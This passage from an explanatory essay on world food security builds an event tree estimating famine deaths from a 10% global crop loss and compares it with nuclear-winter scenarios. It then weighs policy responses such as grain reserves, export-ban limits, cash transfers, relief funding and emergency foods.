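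Burgess and colleagues worry about the effects of overstating the danger. Sri Lanka's government, concerned about pollution, banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021, and the ban contributed to a farming and economic crisis. Kemp and colleagues give no overall probability. They mainly propose more research into worst cases, which Burgess and colleagues accept is worth doing.

### An event tree for a 10% crop loss

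An event tree breaks a disaster into steps and puts a number on each, so that readers can change any number they doubt. This one starts with a single year in which bad weather cuts world crops by 10%, about twice the loss of 1988:

deaths = 10 × U × H × G × K

U is the share of the loss that remains after using stocks and diverting animal feed. H is the number of people who go hungry for each percentage point of world crops still missing. G is the effect of government policy, and K is the share of the newly hungry who die. The last column shows the result of changing one input while the others stay at their middle values.

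| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Deaths, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U: share of loss left uncovered | 20% | 50% | 80% | Guess | 400,000 to 1.6 million |
| H: extra hungry people per point | 4.5 million | 20 million | 48 million | Modelled range, guessed middle | 225,000 to 2.4 million |
| G: policy | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Guess, based partly on 2007–08 | 500,000 to 2 million |
| K: share of the newly hungry who die | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Guess, based partly on Somalia | 100,000 to 5 million |

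One million people die with the middle values, 4,500 with every input at its lowest value, and 38 million with every input at its highest. Even the highest figure is about 0.5% of the world's population, below Kemp and colleagues' 10% threshold.

Estimates of stocks are fairly good, but nobody knows how much owners would release. How long stocks would last also depends on the season. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate that wheat would run out in two to three months if production stopped when stocks were at their lowest. They point out that during both world wars and China's famine, people ate crops normally used as feed, so diverting some feed to people is realistic.

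The range for H comes from Martin and colleagues' model, with the low value from a crop failure in rich regions and the high value from one in poor regions. The high value for G reflects 2007–08, when changes in trade policy nearly doubled the rise in rice prices. The middle value for K is roughly the 2022–24 death toll in Somalia divided by the number of people in IPC Phase 3 or worse.

Within these ranges, the death toll from a 10% loss depends most on K, which reflects health care, relief and peace and changes the result 50-fold. H, which reflects where the crops fail, changes it about 11-fold, while U and G change it only four-fold. The ranking could change with different ranges. The formula treats every percentage point of loss as equally harmful, although the last points probably do more damage because prices climb faster once stocks run low. If the same loss happened again the next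 year and nothing were left to cover it, the middle estimate would double to two million deaths.

Expected deaths also depend on how likely the loss is. Extending the record of past losses gives about a 12% chance per century, and the UK government study cited earlier gives 80%. A guess of 30% implies 300,000 expected deaths per century. At the rate of the 2010s, famines kill that many people in less than three years, mostly because of war.

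Shocks that block sunlight give a very different result. Suppose there is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century, a 20% chance that such a war puts at least 27 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, and two billion deaths if it does. The expected toll is then 40 million deaths, more than 100 times the figure for drought. Only the first number comes from published forecasts, and the other two are guesses. If the three numbers are instead 5%, 2% and 300 million, the expected toll is 300,000. If they are 20%, 50% and five billion, it is 500 million. These estimates leave out smaller nuclear wars. Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

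### What each diagnosis recommends

People who think production is the constraint tend to favour crop research, reserves and emergency foods, while those who think distribution is the constraint tend to favour open trade, cash transfers, relief and diplomacy. These measures work on different timescales and in different disasters, so they conflict mainly by competing for money.

| Measure | What it improves | Helps most in | Helps least in |
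|---|---|---|---|
| Crop research | Production | Slow losses from warming; poor farming regions | A sudden failure this season |
| Grain reserves | Supply for a year or two | Short crop failures and price spikes | Losses that last five years |
| Limits on export bans | Distribution between countries | A failed harvest in one region | A failure in all the main exporters |
| Cash transfers | Access | Places where shops still have food | Sieges; world shortages |
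| Relief and access in war | Distribution within countries | Most of today's famines | A world with no grain to spare |
| Emergency foods | Production | Loss of sunlight | Ordinary droughts |

Crop research takes years to reach farmers, so it cannot help with a drought that has already begun, but it is the main way to keep the third premise true. It also gives poor farming families more to eat and more to sell. Better yields in rich countries would help these families less, because much of the extra grain would go to animal feed and fuel.

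Grain reserves are expensive. Stocking 1% of world use would cost about $7.4 billion at $250 a tonne, before storage costs. Governments that buy in a bad year push prices up further, so the record stocks of 2026 make this a better time than most to buy. Those who see production as the main constraint would probably favor a large reserve in an exporting country, which adds to world supply, while those who see distribution as the constraint would probably favor a small one near people at risk, which protects them from export bans and slow shipping.

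Trade rules are hard to enforce. In 2022, World Trade Organization members agreed not to block exports that the World Food Programme buys for relief. They did not agree to stop banning commercial exports, which supply far more of the grain that importing countries consume.

Relief has the strongest evidence behind it, but money for it is falling. The yearly drop of $3.1 billion in food aid to the five places of highest concern would be enough to buy a reserve of only about 0.4% of world grain use. In the event tree, better relief lowers K, the input that matters most. Relief also depends on early warnings. Chatham House notes gaps in the existing warning systems and reports that the US government shut down one of them, FEWS NET, in January 2025. FEWS NET was publishing again by 2026. In a siege, money and warnings are not enough without pressure on the armed groups that block the roads.

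**Emergency foods** would do almost nothing for Somalia or Sudan, but after a large loss of sunlight they could matter more than anything else on the list. The proposed $30–300 million for research and pilot plants is about a tenth or less of one year's cut in food aid to the five places. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examined an even more extreme case, the complete failure of farming. It concluded that the United States could probably build enough factories to feed its people before its food reserves ran out, even if the disaster struck when stocks were lowest. The United States is among the countries best placed to do this, so the finding is weak evidence about poorer ones. The paper's proposals include drawing up plans to expand production, selling factory-made foods in small markets before any disaster, and holding larger reserves to give builders more time.
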